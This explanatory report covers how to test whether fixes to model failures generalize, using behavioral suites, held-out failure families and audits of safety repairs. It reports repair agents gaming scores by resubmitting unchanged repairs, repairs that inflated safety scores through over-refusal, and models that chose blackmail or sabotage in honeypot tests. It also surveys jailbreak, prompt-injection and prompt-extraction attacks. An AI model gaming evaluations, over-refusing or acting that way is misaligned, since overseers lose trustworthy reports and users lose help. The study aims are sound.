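| Negated hate (harmless) | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 | 0 |
| All cases | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 | 68.8 |

The imaginary model has higher overall accuracy than three of the four real ones because 68.8% of the cases are hateful. SiftNinja scores high on negated hate because it labels almost everything harmless. Neither score means much without the score on the matching functionality, where the correct label is the opposite. In a suite for the invented assistant, the near misses would include experts who say something true and users who quote a false claim to reject it.

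### Recent suites

In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) applied the HateCheck design to Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for harms such as fraud, romance scams and bullying. The suite has 2,332 cases, all written by language models, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. About half the cases are harmless, and some of these are minimal edits, which keep most of a harmful message but remove everything harmful in it.

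The service flagged 91.1% of all harmful cases, but the rate varied with who was speaking. It flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators, 89.9% of those from current victims, and only 63.6% of reports from third parties. The main test did not use the service's setting for reports of harm, so the last figure may understate what the service can do. Minimal edits made up 171 of the 1,153 harmless cases but 10 of the 18 that the service wrongly flagged. ImproveIT Solutions, a software company, paid for the study, and Tuzhykov was the only human reviewer of the labels.

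SITO tests a moderation service, but similar suites exist for chatbots. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes one called SAGE-Eval, which has 104 safety facts and more than 11,000 prompts. Each prompt relates only indirectly to a fact, and the model passes if it brings up the danger without being asked. A companion set of harmless prompts identifies models that have merely learned to refuse. The score is the share of facts on which the model's pass rate reaches a given threshold, so high pass rates on some facts cannot make up for low ones on others.

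### Two uses after a repair

Evaluators run the same suite on the original and the repaired model. Comparing the results shows which functionalities got worse (regressions) and how far the improvement spread to functionalities that the repair data did not include. The table shows invented results for the assistant, with 100 cases per functionality.

| Functionality | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Change (percentage points) |
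|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a false claim from a self-described expert | 60% | 96% | +36 |
| Rejects a false claim in an uploaded document | 70% | 73% | +3 |
| Rejects a false claim from a user who claims no expertise | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| Accepts a true claim from a self-described expert | 98% | 59% | −39 |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The repair removed most of the original failure but also made the assistant contradict experts who were right. The average shows neither change, so the repair appears to have done nothing. A threshold like SAGE-Eval's would not reveal the changes either, because two of the four functionalities reach 90% both before and after the repair. Evaluators therefore have to report each functionality separately.

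The row on uploaded documents matters most for coverage because the repair data contained no documents and the original model had plenty of room to improve. The row on users without expertise is less informative because the assistant passed 92% of those cases before the repair. Developers can read the table this way only if they have a record of which functionalities their repair data included.

Gains and losses can also cancel out within one functionality, so evaluators should count negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Xie, Lai and colleagues (*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, 2021) counted negative flips after fine-tuning BERT again with only the random seed changed. On four language tasks, accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of all cases were negative flips. Evaluators should therefore also run the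 suite on a sham repair, such as a model retrained with only a new seed. They should also check the denominator when comparing published rates. Xie and colleagues divide by all cases, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the cases that the old model got right, which gives a higher figure.

*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that runs this kind of regression test automatically before each release. It perturbs labelled examples and compares two versions of a classifier only on examples that both classify correctly before the change, so that ordinary errors on the originals don't distort the comparison. In one trial, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73%, but its pass rate on a test that inserts extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. The tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons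 and classed 11 as serious enough to block a release. The trial used one model per version, so it can't separate the effects of an update from normal variation between training runs.

### Limits of suites

A suite's results depend on the wording of its templates as well as on the behavior they are meant to test. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found this in SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark that scripts a user's objections to a model's answers. In one template, the user objects to the model's answer and claims to work in the field, but does not say what the right answer is. Adding "I think the answer is" and an answer increased the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 47.5 percentage points for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Some increase is expected, since a model is unlikely to adopt an answer that nobody has stated, but the two templates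 gave very different results for the same functionality, deference to claimed expertise.

This difference also affected one of SycEval's main conclusions, that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. At the two weakest strengths of objection, only the early version named an answer. When Gupta and colleagues named one in both versions, the result reversed in three of the five model conditions. Moving an instruction to answer concisely from the objection to the question reduced caving by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and had no detectable effect in Qwen3-4B. All the models were small, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to larger ones.

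When language models write the test cases, their style can have a similar effect. Tuzhykov had two model families, Claude and Gemini, write almost all of SITO, and a third, Qwen, write 54 cases as a check. The service caught 93.6% of Claude's harmful cases, 89.5% of Gemini's, and 67.9% of Qwen's. The last figure comes from only 28 cases, but it suggests that the main results are too favorable. Generated near misses also need checking, because in the first batch a separate model classified 38 of Gemini's 71 minimal edits as still harmful, and Tuzhykov had to regenerate them.

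After a repair, evaluators can test for these artifacts by rewriting the templates, preferably with a different author or model, and running the suite again. They should also avoid treating every case as independent evidence, since many cases can come from the same template. In HateCheck, 3,495 of the 3,901 texts came from 460 templates before Röttger and colleagues removed doubtful cases.

A suite also covers only what its authors thought of. Microsoft's team wrote tests that had not occurred to Ribeiro and colleagues, such as sentiment inside a hashtag like "#IHateYou". HateCheck leaves out humor, because people disagree about when it is hateful, and anything that depends on earlier messages. Röttger and colleagues therefore say that passing a test shows only the absence of one specific weakness. *AutoTestForge* (2025) points out that CheckList tests one behavior at a time, so it can miss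 failures that occur only when two behaviors are combined. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes a suite that addresses part of this problem by combining six writing styles, five persuasion techniques and 14 safety topics, with 15 prompts for each of the 420 combinations. That suite still can't reveal a failure that depends on something outside those three lists.

Finally, a suite loses much of its value as a test once developers train on it. Röttger and colleagues suggest writing new training examples that resemble the functionalities a model fails. This is a reasonable way to build a repair, but those functionalities then belong to the repair data, and high scores on them are weak evidence of improvement elsewhere. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), *Checking HATECHECK*, found that fine-tuning on HateCheck raised scores on the suite but lowered them on ordinary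 hate-speech data. As with failure families, developers have to hold out entire functionalities when training and choosing a repair, because cases within one functionality often share templates.

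## Holding out whole families of failures

Leave-one-family-out testing checks whether a repair built from some kinds of failure also fixes a kind left out of the repair data. Evaluators can use it on any failures they can sort into groups, such as the functionalities of a behavioral test suite.

### The procedure

Suppose that the invented assistant endorses false claims in four situations: a self-described expert makes the claim, the claim appears in an uploaded document, the user attributes it to an official body, or it appears in a signed code comment. Evaluators treat each situation as a family and take these steps:

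1. Write down a rule that assigns every failure to exactly one family, before anyone builds a repair.
2. Leave one family out, and delete anything in the remaining data that closely copies it.
3. Build the repair from some of the remaining cases, and use others to choose its settings, such as the number of training steps.
4. Test the repaired model on the held-out family and on unused cases from the other three.
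5. Return to the original model, leave out the next family, and repeat until each family has had its turn.

The table shows invented results.

| Family left out | Closed fraction on new cases from the other three families | Closed fraction on the family left out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described expert | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Uploaded document | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Official body | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Signed code comment | 0.91 | 0.05 |

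Here the repair generalizes well between claims in a user's messages. It barely generalizes to claims inside either kind of file, even when the repair data include the other kind.

Developers must also exclude the held-out family from the validation data, which are the cases used to choose settings. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this when testing AdvGuard, a tool that detects attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Each round of testing excludes one family of attacks from both the training data and the validation data.

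Rotation tests a way of building repairs, because every round produces a different model. The developers will probably want to release a repair built from all four families, which leaves no family to test it on. They can use the results of the rounds to estimate how that repair would do on a fifth kind of failure, but an estimate from four families is very uncertain. To test the released model itself, they have to keep another family out of every round.

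### Why a random split is too easy

If evaluators instead held out a random tenth of all the failures, most of the held-out cases would have close relatives in the repair data, because people and programs tend to produce failures in batches. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of tools that detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), describes an extreme case, a public set of attacks that all share the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. A detector trained on nine-tenths of this set could catch the rest just by recognizing the request. Removing exact duplicates would not help, since the endings differ. The study therefore built a replacement set that pairs 850 different requests with endings of the same type.

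A random split therefore measures how well a repair handles new instances of families it already covers, not how well it reaches other families.

### BELUGA

Luz de Araujo and Roth measured the difference between these two kinds of generalization with BELUGA, a method that trains a model on parts of a behavioral test suite and tests it on the parts left out. They applied it to CheckList's suites for three tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative (sentiment), deciding whether two questions mean the same thing (paraphrase), and finding the answer to a question in a passage (reading comprehension). Each task also has an ordinary dataset, such as SQuAD for reading comprehension. They compared four training configurations:

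- Baseline training uses only the ordinary data.
- Suite-only training starts from the baseline model and continues on the suite alone.
- Mixed training uses the ordinary data and the suite together.
- Two-stage training uses the ordinary data first, then continues on the mixture.

The experiments combined each of the three configurations that include the suite with eight training methods, plain fine-tuning and seven meant to improve generalization, for 24 combinations per task. For invariance and directional expectation tests, the model was trained to meet the pass condition itself.

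BELUGA then tests these models at four distances from their training data:

- **Seen functionalities:** new cases from functionalities that the training data included.
- **Unseen functionalities:** each functionality in turn stays out of training.
- **Unseen classes:** a whole class of related functionalities stays out, such as everything to do with negation.
- **Unseen test types:** all the minimum functionality, invariance or directional expectation tests stay out.

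At the end of a rotation, every functionality has a pass rate from a model that did not train on it, and BELUGA averages these pass rates. It combines the average with performance on the ordinary data, using the harmonic mean:

G = 2 × s_T × s_iid / (s_T + s_iid)

Here s_T is the average pass rate on the suite and s_iid is the score on the ordinary test set. A harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low, so a model can't get a high G by passing the suite while scoring poorly on the ordinary test. For scores of 100 and 4, the harmonic mean is 7.7, while the arithmetic mean is 52.

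The table gives G for the baseline and the average G over the 24 combinations. Luz de Araujo and Roth report the averages in the last three columns. The average for seen functionalities is calculated in the same way from the individual scores they published.

| Task | Baseline | Seen functionalities | Unseen functionalities | Unseen classes | Unseen test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.94 | 89.88 | 85.97 | 78.15 | 69.54 |
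| Paraphrase | 74.70 | 88.94 | 75.04 | 72.22 | 71.55 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.58 | 63.27 | 49.23 | 46.66 | 43.46 |

In every task, the average falls with each step away from the training data. For sentiment, training on the suite still helped with unseen functionalities and unseen classes. For paraphrase, almost all of the improvement already disappeared on unseen functionalities. The averages for reading comprehension are low partly because several combinations ruined the model.

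Reading comprehension under plain mixed training is easier to interpret, because the model remained good at its ordinary task. It answered 85.45% of SQuAD questions exactly right, compared with 84.58% for the unrepaired baseline. Its G was 91.35 on seen functionalities and 66.54 on unseen ones, compared with 67.58 for the baseline. Solving the formula for s_T gives pass rates of about 56% for the baseline and, after the repair, 98% on seen functionalities and 54% on unseen ones. The closed fraction is therefore about 0.96 on seen functionalities and −0.04 on unseen ones, a generalization gap of 1.0. Evaluators who tested only new cases from the seen functionalities would have concluded that the repair had fixed nearly everything.

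Suite-only training did much more damage. With plain fine-tuning, exact-match accuracy on SQuAD fell from 84.58% to 3.82%, even though the model did very well on new suite cases from seen functionalities. Some of these models answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. They gave the same kinds of answer on invariance tests, which accept any answer that stays the same, but answered the minimum functionality tests properly. A team that looked only at the suite would have seen no problem.

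Five of the eight training methods led to this collapse, while the other three kept accuracy on SQuAD above 83%. Mixing in ordinary data protected ordinary performance more reliably. Across all tasks and methods, the average score on the ordinary test sets was 89.2 for the baselines, 67.5 after suite-only training and 88.0 after two-stage training. But protecting ordinary performance did not guarantee wider generalization. For reading comprehension, about a third of the 24 combinations significantly improved G on unseen functionalities, and none did so on unseen classes.

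### The HateCheck training study

An earlier experiment gave a similar result for hate speech. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained models on one of two tweet datasets and then on HateCheck, each time leaving out one functionality, one of 11 functionality classes or one of seven target groups. Accuracy rose significantly on held-out functionalities and held-out groups. It fell slightly on held-out classes, but not significantly (p = 0.72 for one dataset and 0.17 for the other).

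The improvement was largest for target groups, probably because HateCheck uses the same templates for every group and changes only the group's name. Holding out a group is therefore not a much harder test than a random split. All the results may also be slightly too favorable, because about half of the held-out cases went into the validation data that the researchers used to choose settings.

The study also found a surface cue in HateCheck, which includes hateful messages with spaces between the letters but no harmless ones written that way. Before training on the suite, one model gave a 98% probability that a tweet asking for a scholarship, with letters spaced this way, was harmless. After training, it gave 1%.

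Both this study and BELUGA used BERT models, which are much smaller and older than current language models and needed separate training for each task. The gaps may differ in size for current models, but the designs do not depend on the type of model.

### Rewriting a rule in an image classifier

How far a repair generalizes also depends on how developers use the repair data. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) compares two repairs built from the same images, with each image class as a family. For example, if a classifier fails to recognize a car with wooden wheels, the developers repair it with images of such cars, then test whether it also recognizes scooters and trucks with wooden wheels.

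One repair is ordinary fine-tuning on the altered images, with "car" as the correct label. The other edits one layer of the network and does not use labels. It starts from a pair of images that differ only in the wheels. Santurkar and colleagues record how the network represents the wooden wheel just before the chosen layer and the normal wheel just after it. They then change the layer's weights slightly so that the first representation leads to the second. In effect, the rest of the network receives a normal wheel, whatever vehicle the wooden wheel is on.

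They tested the two repairs on a large set of existing photographs in which they had automatically found an object or surface and changed its appearance. They counted an error only if the classifier had recognized the original photograph. Because the alteration caused every counted error, they had good reason, which evaluators usually lack, to expect errors in different classes to share a cause.

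Both repairs corrected many errors in the class that supplied the repair images. On other classes, the edit often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, even with three example pairs. Fine-tuning typically caused more errors on those classes than it fixed, so its closed fraction was negative. More training examples often made this worse.

A smaller test with real photographs had a similar outcome. An edit using one artificial image of a police van on a snowy road improved recognition of several other kinds of vehicle in real snow, while fine-tuning on the same image did not. After the edit, the classifier got only three more images wrong than before, out of 246 ordinary test images that contained snow.

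Fine-tuning may do badly in this setup because every repair image has the same label, so the network can learn to associate the altered feature with that label. Santurkar and colleagues saw this when they repaired a classifier that mistook any object with the word "iPod" attached for an iPod. After fine-tuning, the classifier could associate the word with the repair image's class instead.

The study used 30% of the altered test images, including some from the other classes, to choose the layer and other settings, so those classes were not completely held out. Both repairs had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fair, but either might do worse on classes that the developers had never examined.

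### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Leave-one-family-out testing can show that a repair does not reach a family without showing why the model fails on it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a quick diagnosis for a single family. They fine-tune the model on a small number of its failures, then test it on other cases from the same family and on the original test set. The name comes from vaccination, in which a small exposure prepares the body for a disease. There are three main outcomes:

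| Outcome | Performance on the difficult family | Performance on the original test set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises to about the original test level | Stays high | The original training data contained too few cases of this kind |
| 2 | Stays low | Stays high | This type of model has trouble learning the behavior |
| 3 | May or may not improve | Falls | The new cases conflict with the original data, for example because they contain a shortcut |

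Liu and colleagues tried this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. These models often failed when someone added an irrelevant phrase containing a negation, such as "and false is not true". Fine-tuning one model on 100 such examples closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on the original and difficult sets, without harming its original performance (outcome 1). Training on misspelled sentences made little difference to either score (outcome 2), even when the model had access to individual letters, so failing to recognize misspelled words was not the whole problem.

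Sentences that required reasoning about numbers produced outcome 3. One model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its performance on the original test set fell substantially. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples, and the new test set had a shortcut. In 35% of cases, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and the correct answer was "neither" in 95% of those. Three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on the set. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found the same outcome in a model that judges whether a sentence follows from a table of facts. Fine-tuning on up to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on other examples of that kind but reduced it on the original tests.

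Outcome 1 suggests that developers could repair the model by adding examples, and outcome 2 suggests that they may need a different model. But even outcome 1 is little evidence of generalization, because the training and test cases come from the same set. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, point out that a model could succeed by learning that set's peculiarities. They instead kept the type of reasoning the same and changed one other property between training and testing.

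In one experiment, the model had to compare quantities, for example to infer that a marriage lasting more than seven years also lasted more than two. After training on one range of numbers, it generalized poorly to other ranges. In another experiment, it had to recognize that "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" mean the same thing. It had difficulty generalizing from short, simple sentences to long, complex ones, and needed a fairly wide variety of complex sentences in its training data. Rozen and colleagues note that the original inoculation test could have missed the problem with number ranges.

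### How far away the held-out family should be

A held-out family can be so similar to the repair data that the test is almost a random split, or so different that the model fails on it for another reason. To avoid both problems, Chen and colleagues require the held-out benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks used to develop the repair but come from a different distribution, meaning new scenarios or a new subject area. They use deception to illustrate a difference in mechanism. A model may lie because it is under pressure or because someone instructed it to, and a repair for one may not help with the other.

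With the mechanism held fixed, they distinguish three kinds of change.

| What changes | Example from Chen and colleagues | Example for the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Power seeking in text-based games that the repair process did not use | A self-described engineer makes new false claims about buildings |
| Domain | Unsupported claims in a different dataset, which is about checking summaries | A self-described doctor makes false claims about medicine |
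| Format | Hidden instructions that reach the model while it works as an agent with tools | A false claim appears in a signed comment while the assistant edits code |

Some tests change more than one of these, and the agent test in the last row also uses a new domain. If a repair fails such a test, evaluators cannot tell which change was responsible. They learn more by changing the scenario first, then the domain, then the format. A repair that still works for self-described doctors in chat but not in code comments probably has a problem with format. For some failures, Chen and colleagues could not find a separate benchmark, so they divided one benchmark by scenario or domain. This is a weaker test because the two parts may still share an author, writing style and scoring method.

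Keeping the cause fixed is harder than changing the setting. The invented assistant might endorse a false medical claim because it defers to doctors or because it does not know the correct answer. The developers tried to repair only the deference. Evaluators can separate the two causes by first asking the assistant about each claim in neutral wording, without mentioning an expert, and keeping only the claims it correctly rejects. If it then endorses one of them when a doctor makes it, the doctor's authority is the likely reason. Santurkar and colleagues' rule of using only photographs that the classifier recognized before the alteration serves the same purpose.

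The claims that the assistant rejects in neither condition still serve as a control. A repair for deference should not give the assistant medical knowledge, so if the repaired assistant starts rejecting these claims too, it may have become more likely to disagree with everyone.

### Who draws the boundaries

How evaluators group failures into families can change whether a repair appears to generalize. In the HateCheck study, training on the suite generalized to held-out functionalities but not to held-out classes. Neither grouping is wrong, but a developer who reported only the functionality result would make the repair look much better.

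Published labels don't solve this problem. *Beyond AUROC* uses twelve jailbreak families, but three of them apply the same persuasion technique and differ only in which language model wrote the prompts. If evaluators held out one of these and trained on the other two, the training data would still contain the technique, so the test would be much easier than one on a truly held-out family. Grouping the twelve families by the technique the study gives for each leaves eight.

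AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from held-out families on average and raised no false alarms on harmless prompts. It may generalize extremely well. But its four families are named after the tools or papers that produced the attacks, and all four try to extract hidden instructions, so they may have a lot in common despite their separate names.

Holding out a smaller group of failures can make the test harder. In BELUGA's paraphrase suite, one functionality covers relations that work in both directions, so "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?". Another covers relations that do not, such as lying to someone. The two use almost identical templates but require opposite answers, so a model trained on only one can learn to give the same answer whenever it sees the template and get the other entirely wrong. If evaluators hold out the whole class, the model never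 learns this shortcut and may do better on both.

The choice of family can also determine which repair looks best. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several protections against two families of jailbreak, one that evolves prompts by genetic search and one that generates them with a language model. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against two of the protections.

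| Protection | Genetic search | Language-model attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 3% | 19% |
| Prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The guard did much better than the prompt against the genetic search, but the prompt did better against the language-model attacks. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per harmful behavior, compared with 24 for the language model, so the results can't be used to compare the strength of the two families of attack. The change in ranking is still a good reason to test a protection against more than one family before choosing it.

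Clear rules make the boundaries between families harder to adjust after the results are in. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, sorts attacks by the mechanism they use to get past a model's safety controls. It requires each category to have an explicit scope and the rules to always put a given attack in the same category. A team repairing a model could adopt similar rules, have someone outside the team apply them, and report results at two levels of grouping, as BELUGA does.

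Even with fixed rules, a category may have few examples. The first full release of the MLCommons benchmark covers at least one type of attack in each of its eight categories and leaves other types for later. MLCommons also keeps the specific attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from checking how different the categories are in practice.

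## Held-out tests of repairs to language-model safety behavior

Chen and colleagues also kept part of their testing secret, in their case from the AI agents that built the repairs. They applied the same design to ten failures, so their main results don't depend on one kind of failure.

### Ten failures, each with a hidden benchmark

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose an openly available model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights and plenty of room to improve. Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours searching for a repair. In each round, an agent read the results so far, wrote a training program and ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the new model on three to five benchmarks for that failure. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks and tried to raise the combined score, but could not see the test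 questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

One further benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents. The table shows how it differed from the ones they optimized.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | What is new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Questions with false assumptions, and pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Another family of jailbreak and another grading method |
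| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | Agentic tasks with tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Other games from the same benchmark |
| Deception | Says something under pressure that contradicts what it knows | Another kind of incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries |
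| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Scenes with two people, and other occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Another regulation from the same benchmark |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Choices in text adventure games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

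The repair that scored highest on the optimized benchmarks beat the unrepaired model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If repairs did nothing and each comparison were a coin toss, the repair would win all ten about once in 1,000 tries. However, the number of wins doesn't reflect the size of the gains, and two of the hidden benchmarks come from the same source as an optimized one.

For their remaining tests, Chen and colleagues used whichever of the leading repairs for each failure did best on the hidden benchmark. That choice made the hidden benchmark part of the validation data, so they used a separate audit as the final test. They ran it with Petri, a tool in which one language model generates scenarios and exchanges messages with the repaired model while a judge scores the worst behavior. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three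 and five turns.

The improvement on the hidden benchmark persisted when each chosen training method was applied to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is evidence about the method more than about any one repaired model, because each larger model was trained separately.

The evidence on side effects is weaker. Every repair had to pass a check on mathematics, general knowledge and following precise instructions, but a repair failed only if its 95% interval on one of these fell entirely below the original model's. With the sample sizes used, a repair could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. All ten reported repairs passed, but accuracy at following instructions fell in every one, which is unlikely to be chance. In five of them, it fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points.

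### Repairs optimized on one benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested whether it mattered that the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. They had one team of agents repair a model's vulnerability to prompt injection using just one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The winning repair had a closed fraction of 0.709 on that benchmark, but −0.119 and 0.020 on two others that the team had not optimized for. The mean of those two is about −0.05, so the generalization gap is 0.76. The agents never saw any test questions, so the scores alone gave them enough information to overfit.

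A larger experiment on jailbreaks had a similar result. Each of three eight-agent teams optimized a different benchmark. Together the teams proposed 1,188 repairs and scored 453, and 405 passed the checks on general ability and over-refusal. The table shows the closed fraction for the median agent's best repair.

| Benchmark the team optimized | Closed fraction on that benchmark | Mean change in score on three unseen benchmarks |
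|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.693 | within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 0.242 | within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 0.792 | within 0.03 of zero |

The last column describes each team's winning repair on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages are close to zero because results improved on one unseen benchmark and got worse on the other two. A developer who tested only on the first benchmark would have concluded that the repair generalized.

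In the main experiment, by contrast, the agents optimized three jailbreak benchmarks with different types of attack, and the top repair also did better on the hidden benchmark. This suggests that the variety of benchmarks helped, although the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the number of agents. Neither experiment shows how many benchmarks are enough. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many as possible, because it is hard to predict how well a repair optimized on a given benchmark will generalize.

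Progress can be very uneven even when agents optimize several benchmarks for the same failure. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues restricted the kinds of training that agents could use against sycophancy. The table shows the closed fraction that the best repair under each restriction achieved on two of the optimized benchmarks. One covers biased feedback on a user's work, and the other, ELEPHANT, a different form of sycophancy. The combined score is the geometric mean over all the optimized benchmarks.

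| Permitted training | Feedback | ELEPHANT | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 0.410 | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data | 0.370 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Fine-tuning on any data, with a term that keeps outputs close to those of a frozen copy of the model | 0.619 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| Any method | 0.677 | 0.333 | 0.264 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed around 40% of the failure on one benchmark and almost none on the other, whatever data the agents used. Changing the training objective helped much more than changing the data. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and did not test these repairs on the hidden benchmark. The experiment therefore shows what each kind of training can achieve on benchmarks that agents optimize, but not how well the repairs generalize.

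### Higher scores from refusing more

In the single-benchmark jailbreak experiment, some repairs raised their scores by over-correcting. Chen and colleagues rejected repairs that answered fewer than about 58% of the harmless requests, and the worst answered only 6%. The rejected repairs scored much higher than the accepted ones on the optimized benchmark, with a closed fraction of 0.801 compared with 0.286 on HarmBench, and 0.952 compared with 0.431 on StrongREJECT.

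Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when agents repaired ten failures at once in two larger models. The agents optimized a score from 0 to 100, based on Petri audits, for how many failures improved and by how much. For GLM-4-32B, the best accepted repair scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. The rejected repair did better on nine of the ten failures, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected repairs for this model, 69 failed the over-refusal check.

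Even the accepted winner may refuse slightly too often. The judge rated unjustified refusals from 1 (none) to 10, and the unrepaired model's rating was 1.011. The check rejected a repair only if its whole 95% interval lay above 1.024. The winner's rating was 1.047, with an interval from 1.024 to 1.071, so it barely passed. The winner for the other model, Qwen2.5-72B, passed by 0.001. When agents submit hundreds of repairs, the highest-scoring one that passes is likely to be close to the limit and may have passed partly by luck.

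Repairing one failure rarely appeared to make another worse. For GLM-4-32B, 116 of the 340 scored repairs improved all ten failures, and only two made any single failure significantly worse. The trade-off was mostly between reducing the ten failures as a group and keeping the model willing to help.

### Optimized scores and audit scores

If benchmark scores predict generalization, repairs with higher scores should also do better in an audit. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ranked all acceptable repairs by their combined score on the optimized benchmarks, then audited four repairs from different parts of each ranking. The audit scores below run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. Each score comes from 100 three-turn conversations.

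| Repair's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning repair | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement in the audit came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. For prompt injection, the median repair produced a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 points for the winner. For deception, the winner did no better than the median repair. The lowest-ranked deception repair did significantly worse in the audit than leaving the model unrepaired, even though its optimized score was slightly positive.

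Chen and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. The benchmarks may only be able to produce limited generalization. These small models may already be close to the safest behavior they can learn in 30 minutes of training. Or the audit may continue to improve, but too slowly to detect with four repairs per failure. For now, a developer choosing between two repairs in the upper half of such a ranking should not rely on their optimized scores.

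Another experiment supports this advice. Chen and colleagues reran the search for repairs to two failures, allowing only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. For power seeking, the new winning method matched the earlier one on the optimized benchmarks and did much better in the audit. For sycophancy, it beat the earlier one on the optimized benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where the repaired model was only slightly safer than the unrepaired one.

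Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts by the agents and classified 39 as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged repair to get a better score from noise in the evaluation. One such rerun reached the top three of its ranking, although none became a reported result. Even without cheating, the best of about 150 noisy scores will usually overestimate how well the repair works. This affects the comparison with 28 human safety researchers, who, unlike the agents, could not test and revise their ideas. The researchers' best ideas scored lower than the agents' best repairs on all seven failures the researchers worked on.

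In one experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 repairs to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best repair reached an alignment score of 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released, and needed only about 2,400 training examples. The audits of the smaller models were held-out tests, but the agent was optimizing for this audit, so its score is not held-out evidence.

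### Training close to the test or far from it

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues compared different repair data for the same failure. They measured misconduct with honeypot tests, in which a model acting as an agent has a goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it. The unethical options were blackmailing someone, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time.

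Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of similar scenarios, had the model respond, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it did not take the unethical option. Training on these reduced the misconduct rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to act openly and respect society's rules, and removed the instruction before training. These responses more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

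A very different dataset, called "difficult advice", worked just as well with much less text. In it, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools and faces no temptation itself. The table measures training text in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in honeypot tests | Closed fraction |
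|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% | – |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior | 30 million | 15% | 0.32 |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior with reasons | about 30 million | 3% | 0.86 |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior with reasons | 85 million | about 1% | 0.95 |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% | 0.95 |

The last two repairs did equally well on the honeypot tests. They differed on an automated assessment that covers a broader range of misconduct and that none of the training data imitated. Training on scenarios similar to the honeypot tests did not improve results on this assessment, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score. Although the comparison used an older version of the assessment, it is a clear example of a repair that worked on the known failure but did not generalize. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that honeypot tests become less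 useful for detecting misconduct once a model has trained on similar scenarios.

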